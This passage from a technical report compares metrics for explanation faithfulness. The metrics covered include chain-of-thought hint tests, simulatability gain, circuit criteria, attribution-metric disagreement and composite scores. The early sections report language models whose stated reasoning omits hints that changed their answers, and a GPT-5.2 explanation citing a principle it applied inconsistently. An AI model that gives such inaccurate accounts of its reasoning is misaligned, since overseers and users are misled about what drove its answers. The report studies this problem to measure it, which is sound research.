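Here *n* is the number of runs in which the answer switched, *c* is how many of those runs acknowledged the hint, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With ten switched runs per question, the two cases quickly diverge.

| Case | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every question: 4 of 10 runs acknowledge the hint | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
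| Four questions in ten: all runs; the other six: none | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In the first case, a user who asks several times will probably learn about the hint, but in the second, asking again never helps. The test tracks only one influence on the answer, so neither case shows whether each explanation is partly faithful, meaning it discloses some influences and omits others. Even if a metric graded every explanation from 0 to 1, the average might not show whether individual explanations were partly faithful.

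For the professor's hint, faithful@16 was close to 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B but below 0.5 for the two Llama models. More runs made little difference for any of the three models when the hint was in metadata or given by black squares marking an option. Zaman and Srivastava attribute much of the rise for the professor's hint to chains of thought that had simply left the hint out.

Their judge makes this result hard to trust. It agreed with their own annotations 80% of the time, but only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. If all three figures describe the same annotations, it reported an acknowledgement in about one in ten chains that had none. If these errors were independent, there would be about an 83% chance that the judge would report at least one acknowledgement in 16 runs that had none. The flat curves for metadata and black squares suggest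 that the errors were rarer there, but don't rule them out for the professor. The same figures imply that the judge's overall rate was only about a seventh too low, even though most of the acknowledgements it reported were wrong, because its false alarms nearly balanced its misses.

In Anthropic's study, unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, which is a reason to doubt that lack of space is the main cause of omissions. Young found no consistent relationship between length and faithfulness across the 12 models.

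### Predicting the model's other answers

Some measures don't use a yes-or-no question about a hint, including the comparison of attributions that Ambsdorf used. An earlier version by Wu and Mooney gives each explanation its own degree by measuring the *cosine similarity* of the attributions for the answer and the explanation, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A high similarity doesn't show that the explanation is true, because "refused because of her income" and "refused despite her income" may both depend on the word "income".

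Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure how much an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. In one of their tasks, a model reads a patient's details, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains its decision. A second model, the predictor, then reads about a similar patient and predicts the first model's answer, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the *normalized simulatability gain*,

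NSG = (*A*₁ − *A*₀)/(1 − *A*₀),

where *A*₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ its accuracy with it. If 70 of 100 predictions are right without explanations and 79 with them, NSG is 0.09/0.30 = 0.3. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no help, and a negative score means that the explanations made predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets. Both cases in a pair came from the same dataset, and most pairs differed in one or two features. NSG, averaged over five predictors, ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations were also more helpful than those by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's own explanations contained information about it that other models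 could not supply.

NSG measures a net gain, so in the example above the explanations might have corrected 9 predictions and made none wrong, or corrected 14 and made 5 wrong. Mayne and colleagues also counted explanations that led all five predictors to the wrong answer. Among the ten models in their table, the share of such explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the small Qwen 3 0.6B, with 7.7% for GPT-5.2. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men rather than make it swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve.

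NSG has an advantage over hint tests because it doesn't require misleading the model. Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests will become uninformative as hints stop changing better models' answers, though in Young's tests of 12 models, hints still changed 20% to 45% of answers on average, depending on the model. The drawback of NSG is that a false explanation can predict the model's behaviour well. If a loan model relies on an applicant's neighbourhood but its explanation cites her income, the explanation may still help predict decisions about real applicants, because income and neighbourhood are often related.

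### The same explanations under two metrics

The choice of metric made a large difference in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, August 2026), which applied two faithfulness metrics to explanations by four models. The models wrote their explanations as short numbered steps for 310 questions from ECQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions about everyday life.

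The first metric comes from a framework called LExT and averages three scores between 0 and 1:

- the share of questions generated from the explanation that the model judges answerable from it;
- whether the model changes its answer when it reads a version of the explanation rewritten to support another option;
- whether the model recognises that it lacks information after the tester deletes the explanation's most important words.

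The second metric, adapted from work by Madsen and colleagues, edits the explanation as little as possible to make it support another option. The explanation counts as faithful if the model, reading the edited version in a new session, chooses that option. Since this test gives only a yes or a no, Dhaini and colleagues also converted the LExT score to a yes or a no. They called an explanation faithful if its score reached the 75th percentile for that model and dataset, the score that about three quarters of explanations fall below.

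| Model | Opposite verdicts | Faithful by LExT only | Faithful by the second metric only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 158 (51.0%) | 95 | 63 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 168 (54.2%) | 131 | 37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 162 (52.3%) | 117 | 45 |
| Mistral-7B | 111 (35.8%) | 74 | 37 |

On average, LExT and the second metric disagree 48.3% of the time, about as often as two coin tosses would, even though one of LExT's three parts is nearly the same test as the second metric.

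The cut-off probably accounts for some of this. A quarter of 310 explanations is about 78, yet for Llama-3.3-70B, LExT passed 131 that the other metric did not, plus any that both passed. This is probably because many explanations tied at the cut-off, and every tie counts as faithful. The 48.3% therefore depends on the cut-off rule as well as the two metrics, and a stricter rule for ties would change it, perhaps considerably.

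Both metrics also depend on how the model responds when the explanation is fed back to it. The response shows whether the model can follow the explanation, but the model may follow one that had nothing to do with its original answer. Dhaini and colleagues acknowledge that neither metric directly reveals the model's internal reasoning.

### Circuits

An explanation of a language model can also be a part of the model itself. A *circuit* is a set of components thought to perform a particular task. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues identified a circuit in the language model GPT-2 small for completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit consists of 26 attention heads, which are components that move information between words.

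Their measure of performance, *F*, is the score the model gives to the right name minus the score it gives to the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. To test a circuit, they leave its components alone and replace the output of each of the others with its average over similar sentences. Write *M* for the whole model, *C* for the circuit, and *C*∖*K* for the circuit without a set of components *K*. Their three criteria are:

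- *Faithfulness*: |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small, so the circuit alone performs about as well as the model.
- *Completeness*: |*F*(*C*∖*K*) − *F*(*M*∖*K*)| is small for every set *K* of the circuit's components, so the circuit and the model respond alike to damage.
- *Minimality*: for every component *v* in the circuit, there is a set *K* of its other components such that removing *v* as well as *K* changes *F* substantially.

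Suppose a model has three heads, *a*, *b* and *d*, and someone proposes {*a*, *b*} as the circuit.

| Heads left alone | *F* |
|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *d* (whole model) | 4.0 |
| *a*, *b* (proposed circuit) | 3.6 |
| *b*, *d* | 3.4 |
| *a* | 2.4 |
| *b* | 2.2 |
| None | 2.0 |

The circuit recovers 3.6/4.0 = 90% of the model's performance. It is also minimal, because removing *a* lowers *F* to 2.2 and removing *b* lowers it to 2.4. But it is not complete. Without *a*, the circuit scores 2.2 and the model scores 3.4, because *d* partly compensates for its removal. Wang and colleagues found backup heads of this sort in GPT-2 small. Their circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance, but completeness is harder to establish because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, and researchers can check only some of them.

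Completeness here describes how a circuit behaves when parts are missing, whereas in the Co-12 it means how much of the model's behaviour an explanation covers. Faithfulness is narrower too, since a circuit could match the model's average performance while making different mistakes on individual sentences.

### Ways of removing the rest of the network

The 90% in the example compares the circuit with a score of zero, but the model scores 2.0 even with all three heads replaced. Measured from there, the recovered share is

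(*F*(*C*) − *F*(∅))/(*F*(*M*) − *F*(∅)) = (3.6 − 2.0)/(4.0 − 2.0) = 80%,

where ∅ means that no head is left alone. The share also depends on the replacement values. A researcher can replace a component's output with zero, with its average, or with its output for another sentence. If zeros brought *F*(*C*) down to 2.8, the simple share would fall from 90% to 70%, although the circuit contained the same heads.

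In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders found that scores for published circuits were highly sensitive to seemingly minor choices, such as the replacement values and whether the test removes whole components or individual connections between them. They conclude that the method of removal partly determines the task the circuit has to perform. In the example about Mary and John, replacement values averaged over similar sentences preserve the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose the right name. Averages over unrelated text would remove that information, so the circuit would also have to work out that a name should come next.

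A common benchmark at least makes researchers use the same procedure. *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (2025), by Aaron Mueller and colleagues, compares methods for finding circuits across several models and tasks, including Wang's. It measures the recovered share for circuits of many sizes, taking the score with everything replaced as zero. It then computes the area under the curve of recovered share against circuit size, where higher is better, and the area between that curve and 1, where lower is better.

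Two scores are necessary because a circuit can outperform the whole model, giving a recovered share above 1, if it leaves out components that work against the right answer. Suppose circuits of three sizes recover shares of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2. The average share is 0.9, and the average distance from 1 is 0.23. If the last share rose to 1.5, the average share would improve to 1.0, but the average distance would worsen to 0.33. The average share measures how well the circuits capture the components that help with the task, while the average distance measures how closely they reproduce what the model does, including its weaknesses. The average distance is closer to faithfulness as the rest of this report uses the word.

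## When metrics of the same property disagree

The two faithfulness tests gave opposite results for about half of the language models' explanations. Metrics for feature attributions also disagree, and researchers have compared many more of those. If two metrics of the same property rank explanation methods differently, the choice of metric helps determine which method ranks highest. A score can therefore mislead even before anyone combines it with scores for other properties.

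### Reliability and validity

Psychologists have a similar problem with tests of anxiety or intelligence, because they have no right answer to check the results against. They distinguish *validity*, whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, from *reliability*, whether it gives consistent results. Measuring people's heads with a tape gives consistent results but isn't a valid test of intelligence. A test with inconsistent results can't be valid either. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied this reasoning to metrics for heatmaps, since nobody knows how much each pixel matters to a network.

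They trained one network to classify small photographs of animals and vehicles, then made heatmaps for 10,000 test images with four methods, including a version of SHAP. As a fifth "method" they added an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. They scored the heatmaps with three metrics:

- AOPC, the average drop in the network's output when a program removes the most relevant pixels first (higher is better);
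- the same average when the program removes the least relevant pixels first (lower is better);
- the correlation between each pixel's relevance and the drop when the program changes that pixel alone (higher is better).

"Removing" a pixel meant giving it either the average colour of the dataset or a random colour.

Under any one metric, each image produces a ranking of the methods, much as each examiner produces a ranking of candidates. Tomsett and colleagues measured the agreement between images with *Krippendorff's alpha*,

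*α* = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and *D*ₑ is the disagreement that chance alone would produce. An *α* of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings are no more alike than random ones. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, so even then the images disagreed about half as much as random rankings would. That value also owed something to the edge detector, which usually ranked low. Among the four real methods the highest *α* was 0.37.

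A low *α* may mean that the metric is faulty, or that one method really is more faithful for frogs and another for ships. Tomsett and colleagues say these causes are very hard to separate because the network, the method and the metric all affect the score. Whatever the cause, the methods' average scores are a poor guide to which one will produce the best heatmap for the next image.

Changing the order of removal reversed the ranking of methods. When the most relevant pixels went first, the best method was either SHAP or *gradient × input*, depending on the replacement colour. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's value by the output's sensitivity to it. When the least relevant pixels went first, the edge detector and a method called deep Taylor decomposition did best, SHAP came third and gradient × input came last. The edge detector gives little relevance to large areas of a single colour,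 and painting those areas in the average colour destroys little information, so the network's output hardly falls.

These results come from one network and one set of images, and Tomsett and colleagues present them only to illustrate that such metrics can be unreliable. They advise other researchers to run the same checks on their own models. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) has since adopted two of the checks.

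### Fourteen metrics and three dummies

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, compared 14 metrics on nine heatmap methods and three dummies: random numbers, an edge detector, and a fixed blob in the middle of the image. They used 2,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. For each metric, they averaged each method's scores, then compared the metrics' results using *Kendall's τ*. Without ties, *τ* is the share of method pairs that two metrics rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Twelve methods form 66 pairs, so a *τ* of 0.9 means that two metrics agree on the order of about 63 pairs.

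| Pair of metrics | What they measure | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, VGG-16 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy and sparseness | Compactness | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Maximum and average sensitivity | Stability | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Randomizing the parameters and switching the class | Dependence on the model and its output | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.53 |

Entropy and sparseness are nearly interchangeable, as expected, since both are calculated from the same list of attributions and need no altered inputs. No two of the six faithfulness metrics had a statistically significant correlation in all three settings. The closest pair, which both correlate attributions with drops in the output, reached 0.82 and 0.73 on ImageNet. The faithfulness metrics may still be related, because a moderate correlation can easily miss significance with only twelve methods, but they are clearly much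 less interchangeable than the compactness metrics.

Even a single faithfulness metric could give conflicting results when its baseline changed. Stassin and colleagues ran these metrics with four baselines: black, white and two kinds of random value. One metric, which removes whole patches of the image, kept a *τ* above 0.85 whichever two baselines they compared. For the other metrics, *τ* was always below 0.9 and sometimes below 0.2. When *τ* is below 0.2, two versions of the same metric agree on fewer than 60% of the pairs.

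None of the three dummies is designed to identify the pixels that matter to the network, so Stassin and colleagues expected faithfulness metrics to rank them all poorly, but no metric did so consistently. Two deletion metrics ranked the random numbers highly with ResNet-50, and a third metric ranked the blob first or last depending on the dataset.

The random numbers may have done well because deleting pixels scattered across the picture damages all of it at once. The blob is a fixed map, but it can be right by luck, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle and the pixels there may matter to the network. A high rank for random numbers is therefore stronger evidence against a metric than a high rank for the blob.

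Dummies can also expose problems with metrics of other properties. When Stassin and colleagues randomized the network's parameters, the random numbers scored well because they change every time the program runs, whether or not the network has changed.

### Agreement among metrics for documents

More recent evidence shows closer agreement among some faithfulness metrics. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) scored 13 explanation methods with 17 metrics, using four models that process documents such as forms, receipts and letters. Across eight datasets, five faithfulness metrics correlated strongly with one another: AOPC, sufficiency, the area between two deletion curves, and two correlations between attributions and changes in output. A sixth correlated moderately with these five, at about 0.5 to 0.65. Infidelity and *monotonicity* did not correlate with any other faithfulness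 metric.

Both of these failures occurred because the metric barely separated the methods, so it couldn't agree with one that did. Monotonicity is 1 if the model's output moves steadily in one direction as the program changes features in order of importance, and 0 otherwise. Small fluctuations usually broke the pattern, so most scores were 0. Stassin and colleagues had the same problem and replaced the yes-or-no answer with a percentage. Infidelity, which Saifullah and colleagues computed by adding noise to the inputs, was almost the same for every method except the two based on attention.

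The strong correlations result partly from the study's design. For each type of input, Saifullah and colleagues chose the baseline that disturbed the model least and used it for nearly every metric that needs one. This removed a source of disagreement that had been large in the earlier study. They also used the same baselines to compute the attributions. The method they found most faithful overall was *occlusion*, which covers part of the input and records the change in the output. Most of the five metrics do something very similar, so their agreement about occlusion is weaker evidence than agreement among five unrelated tests.

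### Correlations within a group

A correlation between two metrics also depends on which scores the researcher ranks together. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose a metric for how well an explanation can reproduce a model's predictions. They turn the explanation into one curve per feature, showing how much each value of that feature adds to the output. They then add up the curves and measure how well the sum matches the model's outputs on new data. The score, *R*², is 1 if the match is perfect and 0 if the sum does no better than always predicting the model's average output.

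They compared this score with infidelity for four explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, on 13 datasets. The correlation between the two metrics was 0.12 when they ranked all the results together, and averaged 0.43 when they ranked the four methods separately within each of 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and training-test split.

An invented example shows how the two figures can differ.

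| Model | Method | *R*² (higher is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | A | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Loans | B | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Loans | C | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| Heart disease | A | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| Heart disease | B | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Heart disease | C | 0.4 | 0.03 |

For each model, both metrics put A first and C last, so the correlation within a model is 1. Ranking all six rows together, from best to worst on each metric, gives a correlation of −0.54. Infidelity is a squared error in the units of the model's output, so a model whose output varies little tends to get low values whatever the explanation method. A bank choosing between A, B and C to explain its loan model needs to know whether the metrics agree within that model. The pooled correlation is more relevant to someone studying which models are easy to explain.

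Pooling can also make agreement look stronger than it is. The correlation between *R*² and *faithfulness correlation*, a metric that compares summed attributions with drops in output, was 0.63 in the pooled ranking but 0.45 within combinations.

Even 0.43 is a modest correlation. With four methods, the rankings A, B, C, D and C, A, B, D have a correlation of 0.4, yet they put different methods first.

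### Explanations damaged on purpose

When two metrics disagree, their correlation can't show which is right. Selbæk and Hammer therefore damaged explanations and checked whether each metric rated the original above the damaged copy, which should score worse. They either added noise to the curves or shuffled each curve so that its heights no longer matched the right feature values. Choosing at random would give the right order 50% of the time.

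| Metric | Noise half the size of the curve | Noise twice the size of the curve | Shuffled curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| *R*² of the rebuilt predictions | 93% | 98% | 99% |
| Max-sensitivity | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | 76% | 96% | 35% |
| Sparseness | 37% | 36% | 29% |
| Entropy | 34% | 34% | 28% |

Infidelity detected noise fairly well but usually gave the shuffled explanation a better score than the original. Selbæk and Hammer argue that this happens because shuffling preserves the sizes of the attributions, and infidelity mostly tests size.

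There may be another cause. Suppose any income above $50,000 adds 0.4 to an applicant's score, and she earns $80,000. An attribution of 0.4 correctly measures what her income contributes compared with a low income. But raising or lowering her income slightly doesn't change her score, so infidelity computed with small changes counts the 0.4 as an error. Selbæk and Hammer used small random changes, so their version may have penalised correct attributions.

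Sparseness and entropy did worse than chance because noise tends to inflate a few attributions, which makes the explanation look more concentrated. This is a good reason not to treat a compact explanation as a better one, but it isn't a defect in the metrics, since neither measures faithfulness.

Max-sensitivity detected the damaged explanations almost every time, although it measures stability. Noise and shuffling make the curves jagged, so neighbouring inputs get different explanations. But its rankings of the four undamaged methods had almost no correlation with *R*² within the 1,040 combinations (0.04). A metric can therefore be good at detecting damaged explanations but little help in choosing the most faithful of several reasonable ones.

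### Three metrics with three winners

Metrics can disagree even without noise, small samples or a poorly understood model. Shanklin and colleagues show this with a model that has four yes-or-no features. They explain its output for an input where every feature is 1, using a baseline where every feature is 0. The calculation needs these outputs.

| Features left at 1 | Output |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 20 |
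| 2, 3 and 4 | 8 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 17 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 18 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 19 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 |

They then compare three attributions. Infidelity uses all four numbers and removes one feature at a time. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the two features with the highest attributions.

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
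|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) matches these drops exactly, so its infidelity is 0. But its top two features, 1 and 2, give an output of only 1 by themselves, so its sufficiency is 20 − 1 = 19, the worst of the three. Features 2 and 3 by themselves give an output of 7, for a better sufficiency of 13. The attribution (2, 1, 4, 3) has the best comprehensiveness, because removing its top two features, 3 and 4, lowers the output from 20 to 1.

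The example shows that such reversals are possible, but not that they are common. Even the explanation that ranks first on sufficiency does poorly, since keeping only its two features loses 13 of the 20 points. An evaluator who saw only the ranking would miss this.

### What the metrics disagree about

Shanklin and colleagues break each metric into three parts (comparisons, assessments and aggregation) to find where metrics of the same property disagree. For example, comprehensiveness and AOPC both assess a comparison by the drop in output, but comprehensiveness uses one comparison, while AOPC uses one at each step of the deletion curve. They rebuild eight metrics from these parts and sort them by what each requires of an explanation.

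| Claim about the model | Metrics that test it |
|---|---|
| The attributions predict or track changes in the output | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| The output depends on the selected features | Comprehensiveness, AOPC, and the change in output after perturbing the important features |
| The selected features are enough, or the others make no difference | Sufficiency, the insertion curve, and the change in output after perturbing the unimportant features |

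An explanation often doesn't state exactly what it claims. If a bank lists income and credit history as its reasons for a refusal, it may mean that the refusal depended on them, or that they alone would have been enough for it. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is *incompletely specified*. It requires an explanation to be accurate about the model, but people can still differ over what the explanation claims, what it compares the input with and how many exceptions it allows. On this view, researchers can't say which metric is right until they have decided what the explanation claims.

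They consider two other interpretations of the disagreement. People may have rival concepts of faithfulness, as they do of fairness or privacy. One person may require the model's internal computation to use the features that the explanation names, while another requires only that removing those features lowers the score. Alternatively, the metrics may be imperfect measures of the same quantity, like thermometers in one room that give different readings.

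Noise can explain part of the disagreement in experiments, but not the disagreement in the four-feature example, where every number is exact. If noise were the main problem, metrics should converge as researchers try more perturbations and repeat the random replacements. Some metrics also fail for technical reasons unrelated to the concept, as with the monotonicity scores that were nearly all 0.

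A dispute over concepts should continue even after everyone agrees on the claim and the comparisons. Take two models that give the same output for every input but compute it differently. A metric that uses only outputs will give an explanation the same score for both models, so anyone who thinks the explanation describes one better must be using another standard. Shanklin and colleagues' analysis is poorly suited to finding such disputes because it includes only metrics that compare a fixed model's outputs for different inputs. This choice is partly why they find a common standard among the eight metrics. They limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales, and rival concepts seem more likely to matter for circuits, which are meant to describe the computation itself.

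If incomplete specification is the main cause, most of the disagreement should disappear once people specify the claim, the baseline and the aggregation rule. Experiments partly support this. Stassin and colleagues found that changing only the baseline could reorder the methods, and a different baseline often means a different comparison. But Shanklin and colleagues allow that the choice of baseline may sometimes be a matter of measurement error rather than a different comparison. In *DocXEval*, sufficiency correlated strongly with AOPC although the two test different claims, so the difference between claims may often matter little in practice. A more direct test would use models with known formulas, keep the baseline fixed and vary only the claim.

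Incomplete specification is still the best explanation of the exact reversals. It doesn't explain every case where a metric disagrees with the rest, because some of those metrics work badly.

### Reasons for refusing credit

If the concept of faithfulness leaves choices open, the purpose of an explanation may settle them. Shanklin and colleagues examine this using *adverse action notices*, which lenders in the United States have had to send to people they refuse since the Equal Credit Opportunity Act was amended in 1976. They report that the official interpretation of the Act's regulation requires the stated reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered, and forbids leaving out a principal reason. It doesn't require the lender to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

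The notices are meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their refusals, and to help applicants improve their records or correct mistakes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees the regulation, stated in 2022 that the duty to explain applies in full when lenders use complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the duty remains.

The procedure from Wells Fargo researchers first groups related features into factors. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and a reference applicant's score among them, then names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this gives notices of equal length the same ranking as one faithfulness metric. For many sets of factors, the metric replaces the applicant's values with the reference values, then correlates the fall in the risk score with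 the fraction of the named factors that each set contains. They can therefore examine the procedure's choices as they would a metric's.

The setting gives fairly clear guidance on which reference applicant to use. Shanklin and colleagues argue for someone who only just qualifies, partly because a notice explains why the bank refused an application instead of approving it. One of the two official examples supports their choice, but the other uses the average of all applicants, so the regulation allows their choice without requiring it.

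The setting gives much less guidance on factors that act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of credit raise the risk score only together. They contrast this with a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad. Here are both cases with a penalty of 4 and an applicant for whom both factors are bad.

| When the penalty applies | Shapley value of each factor | Fall in risk from correcting one | Fall in risk from correcting both |
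|---|---|---|---|
| Only if both factors are bad | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| If either factor is bad | 2 | 0 | 4 |

If missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, as before, a two-reason notice based on Shapley values leaves out both interacting factors in both cases. Ranking each factor by the effect of correcting it alone would put the interacting factors at the top in the first case. In the second case, it would score them both zero, although together they add more to the applicant's risk than missed payments do.

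Shanklin and colleagues don't choose between these rules. Shapley values avoid counting the whole joint effect twice, but the notice is meant to educate, which is a reason to tell people about the corrections that would help most. The disclosure rules don't specify which consideration takes priority. Shanklin and colleagues also leave justifying the assessment and the aggregation rule for future work.

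The bank also chooses how to group features. If it treated credit history and credit use as one factor, that factor would receive all 4 points and come first in the notice. The bank could therefore change its stated reasons without changing its model or reference applicant.

### Checks before relying on a metric

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by writing down the claim being tested before they choose a metric. For a refused applicant, the claim might be that her risk score would fall by 4 if her credit use matched that of someone who only just qualified. This specifies the baseline and the change to test. It also shows that sufficiency is the wrong metric, because sufficiency measures whether credit use alone would have led to the refusal, which is a different claim.

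The next check is to score explanations that should do badly, such as random attributions or shuffled copies of real ones. A bank could also score a single list of reasons given to every applicant. That list might be right for many people by luck, like the blob in the middle of a photograph, so a method that can't beat it tells applicants little about their own cases. Passing these checks is only a minimum requirement, as max-sensitivity showed.

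Tomsett and colleagues recommend using several metrics, and Stassin and colleagues recommend several baselines. The metrics should not be redundant. Adding sparseness to entropy, for example, provides almost no new information. Researchers should report how well the metrics agree for each model and dataset separately, so that differences between models don't distort the agreement.

When metrics that test different claims disagree, the evaluator can rely on the one that tests the stated claim and report the others along with the claims they test. If the disagreeing metrics test the same claim with the same baseline, the evaluator should look for a fault, such as too few perturbations or a metric that gives every method nearly the same score.

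## Combining the scores into one

After an evaluator has chosen and checked several metrics, the scores rarely all favour the same explanation method. A *composite score* combines them into one number. The main argument for it is that someone has to choose. A bank that prefers a long but faithful explanation to a brief and less faithful one has decided that the gain in faithfulness outweighs the loss of brevity, whether or not it writes down a formula, and a formula at least lets other people examine the decision. A single number is also necessary for training, because a procedure that adjusts a model step by step to improve its explanations has to determine whether a step that raises faithfulness but lowers compactness is an improvement. LIME already minimises such a number, the sum of an error and a measure of complexity.

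Statisticians have met the same problem when ranking countries by competitiveness or innovation. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, mentions a review that listed more than 160 such indices. It warns that one number, though easier to interpret than many, may disguise serious failings in some dimensions. It also reports that "non-aggregators" would stop at a list of separate indicators, mainly because they consider the weights arbitrary. The handbook sets out ten steps for building an index well, without trying to settle that dispute.

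For explanation scores, the main steps are to align the directions of the metrics, rescale them, choose weights, combine the scores, and test how far the result depends on those choices. The metrics already do some combining themselves, through the aggregation rules that Shanklin and colleagues identified.

### Aligning and rescaling

Infidelity, sufficiency and max-sensitivity are better when low, and comprehensiveness is better when high, so adding them without reversing some would reward bad explanations. Subtracting a score from a fixed number reverses its direction and keeps the distances between scores. Taking the reciprocal also reverses it but changes the distances. Suppose three explanations have 2, 4 and 20 features, and fewer is better. Subtracting from 20 gives 18, 16 and 0, so the second explanation scores nearly as well as the first. The reciprocals are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.05, which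 put the second explanation closer to the third. Both methods keep the same order, but they can lead to different combined scores because an average depends on the distances.

The scores also need comparable units. If *x* is a method's score on one metric, the two most common ways of rescaling it are

min–max: *v* = (*x* − lowest)/(highest − lowest),

standard score: *z* = (*x* − mean)/(standard deviation),

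where the lowest, highest, mean and standard deviation come from the methods under comparison. Min–max rescaling gives the worst method 0 and the best 1. A standard score measures how far a method is from the average, in units of the typical distance from it, and is negative for methods below the average.

Both can turn a trivial difference into a large one. If every method names four or five features, min–max rescaling gives the five-feature methods 0 and the four-feature methods 1. It would give the same scores if the counts were 40 and 4. Stradiotti and colleagues left complexity out of their experiments because they had capped the number of features in each explanation, which left complexity with only a marginal effect on quality. If they had included it after min–max rescaling, it might have had more than a marginal effect on the total.

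### How a poor method can reorder two others

Rescaling scores based on the methods being compared has a stranger consequence. Suppose an evaluator scores three methods on faithfulness and stability, rescales both sets of scores with min–max, and averages them. She then adds a fourth method, D, which is completely unfaithful.

| Method | Faithfulness | Stability | Average after rescaling, without D | Average after rescaling, with D |
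|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.7 | – | 0.33 |

A is well ahead of B until D is added to the comparison, and then B is ahead of A. The order changes even though A and B are the same as before and nobody would choose D, which is worse than C on both properties.

This happens because D widens the range of faithfulness scores from 0.2 to 0.8. A's lead over B in faithfulness, 0.2, was the whole range without D and is a quarter of it with D. B's lead in stability, 0.1, is a third of the range with or without D. Standard scores also put B ahead of A, because D increases the standard deviation of the faithfulness scores. The OECD handbook warns that extreme values can become "unintended benchmarks", as D has here.

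The solution is to fix the ends of each scale before looking at the methods. The ends might be the scores of a random explanation and a correct one, or the theoretical limits of the metric. If the limits here are 0 and 1, A averages 0.65 and B averages 0.60, whether or not D is included. Fixed ends can still be badly chosen, but adding a method does not change them.

### A weight is an exchange rate

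In a weighted sum, the weights and the scaling of each property together determine how much of one property makes up for a loss of another. Suppose an evaluator weights faithfulness and compactness equally. Faithfulness runs from 0 to 1, and she rescales compactness so that 21 features score 0 and one feature scores 1. Each extra feature then lowers the compactness score by 0.05, so it must raise faithfulness by at least 0.05 to be worth including. If she sets the worst case at 11 features instead, each extra feature must raise faithfulness by at least 0.1, even though the weights are still equal.

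In general, if *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights of two properties and *r*₁ and *r*₂ the ranges over which she rescaled them, one unit of the first property is worth

(*w*₁/*r*₁)/(*w*₂/*r*₂)

units of the second. A question such as "how important is compactness?" therefore has no definite answer as a weight until someone states the range. This is a further reason not to use the ratings that Liao and colleagues collected as weights, since their participants did not consider how much each criterion would vary between explanations.

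A better question is how much of one property someone would give up to move another from the worst end of its scale to the best. A developer might say she would accept a loss of 0.25 in faithfulness to cut an explanation from 21 features to one. The full range of compactness is then worth a quarter of the full range of faithfulness, which gives weights of 0.2 and 0.8. Evaluators often use equal weights because they have no grounds for others, but this choice is not neutral, since it implies that the developer would give up the full range of faithfulness for the same cut.

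### Five rules of combination

Let *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ be a method's rescaled scores on *n* properties, with weights that add up to 1. Four of the usual rules are short:

- weighted sum: Σ *wⱼvⱼ*;
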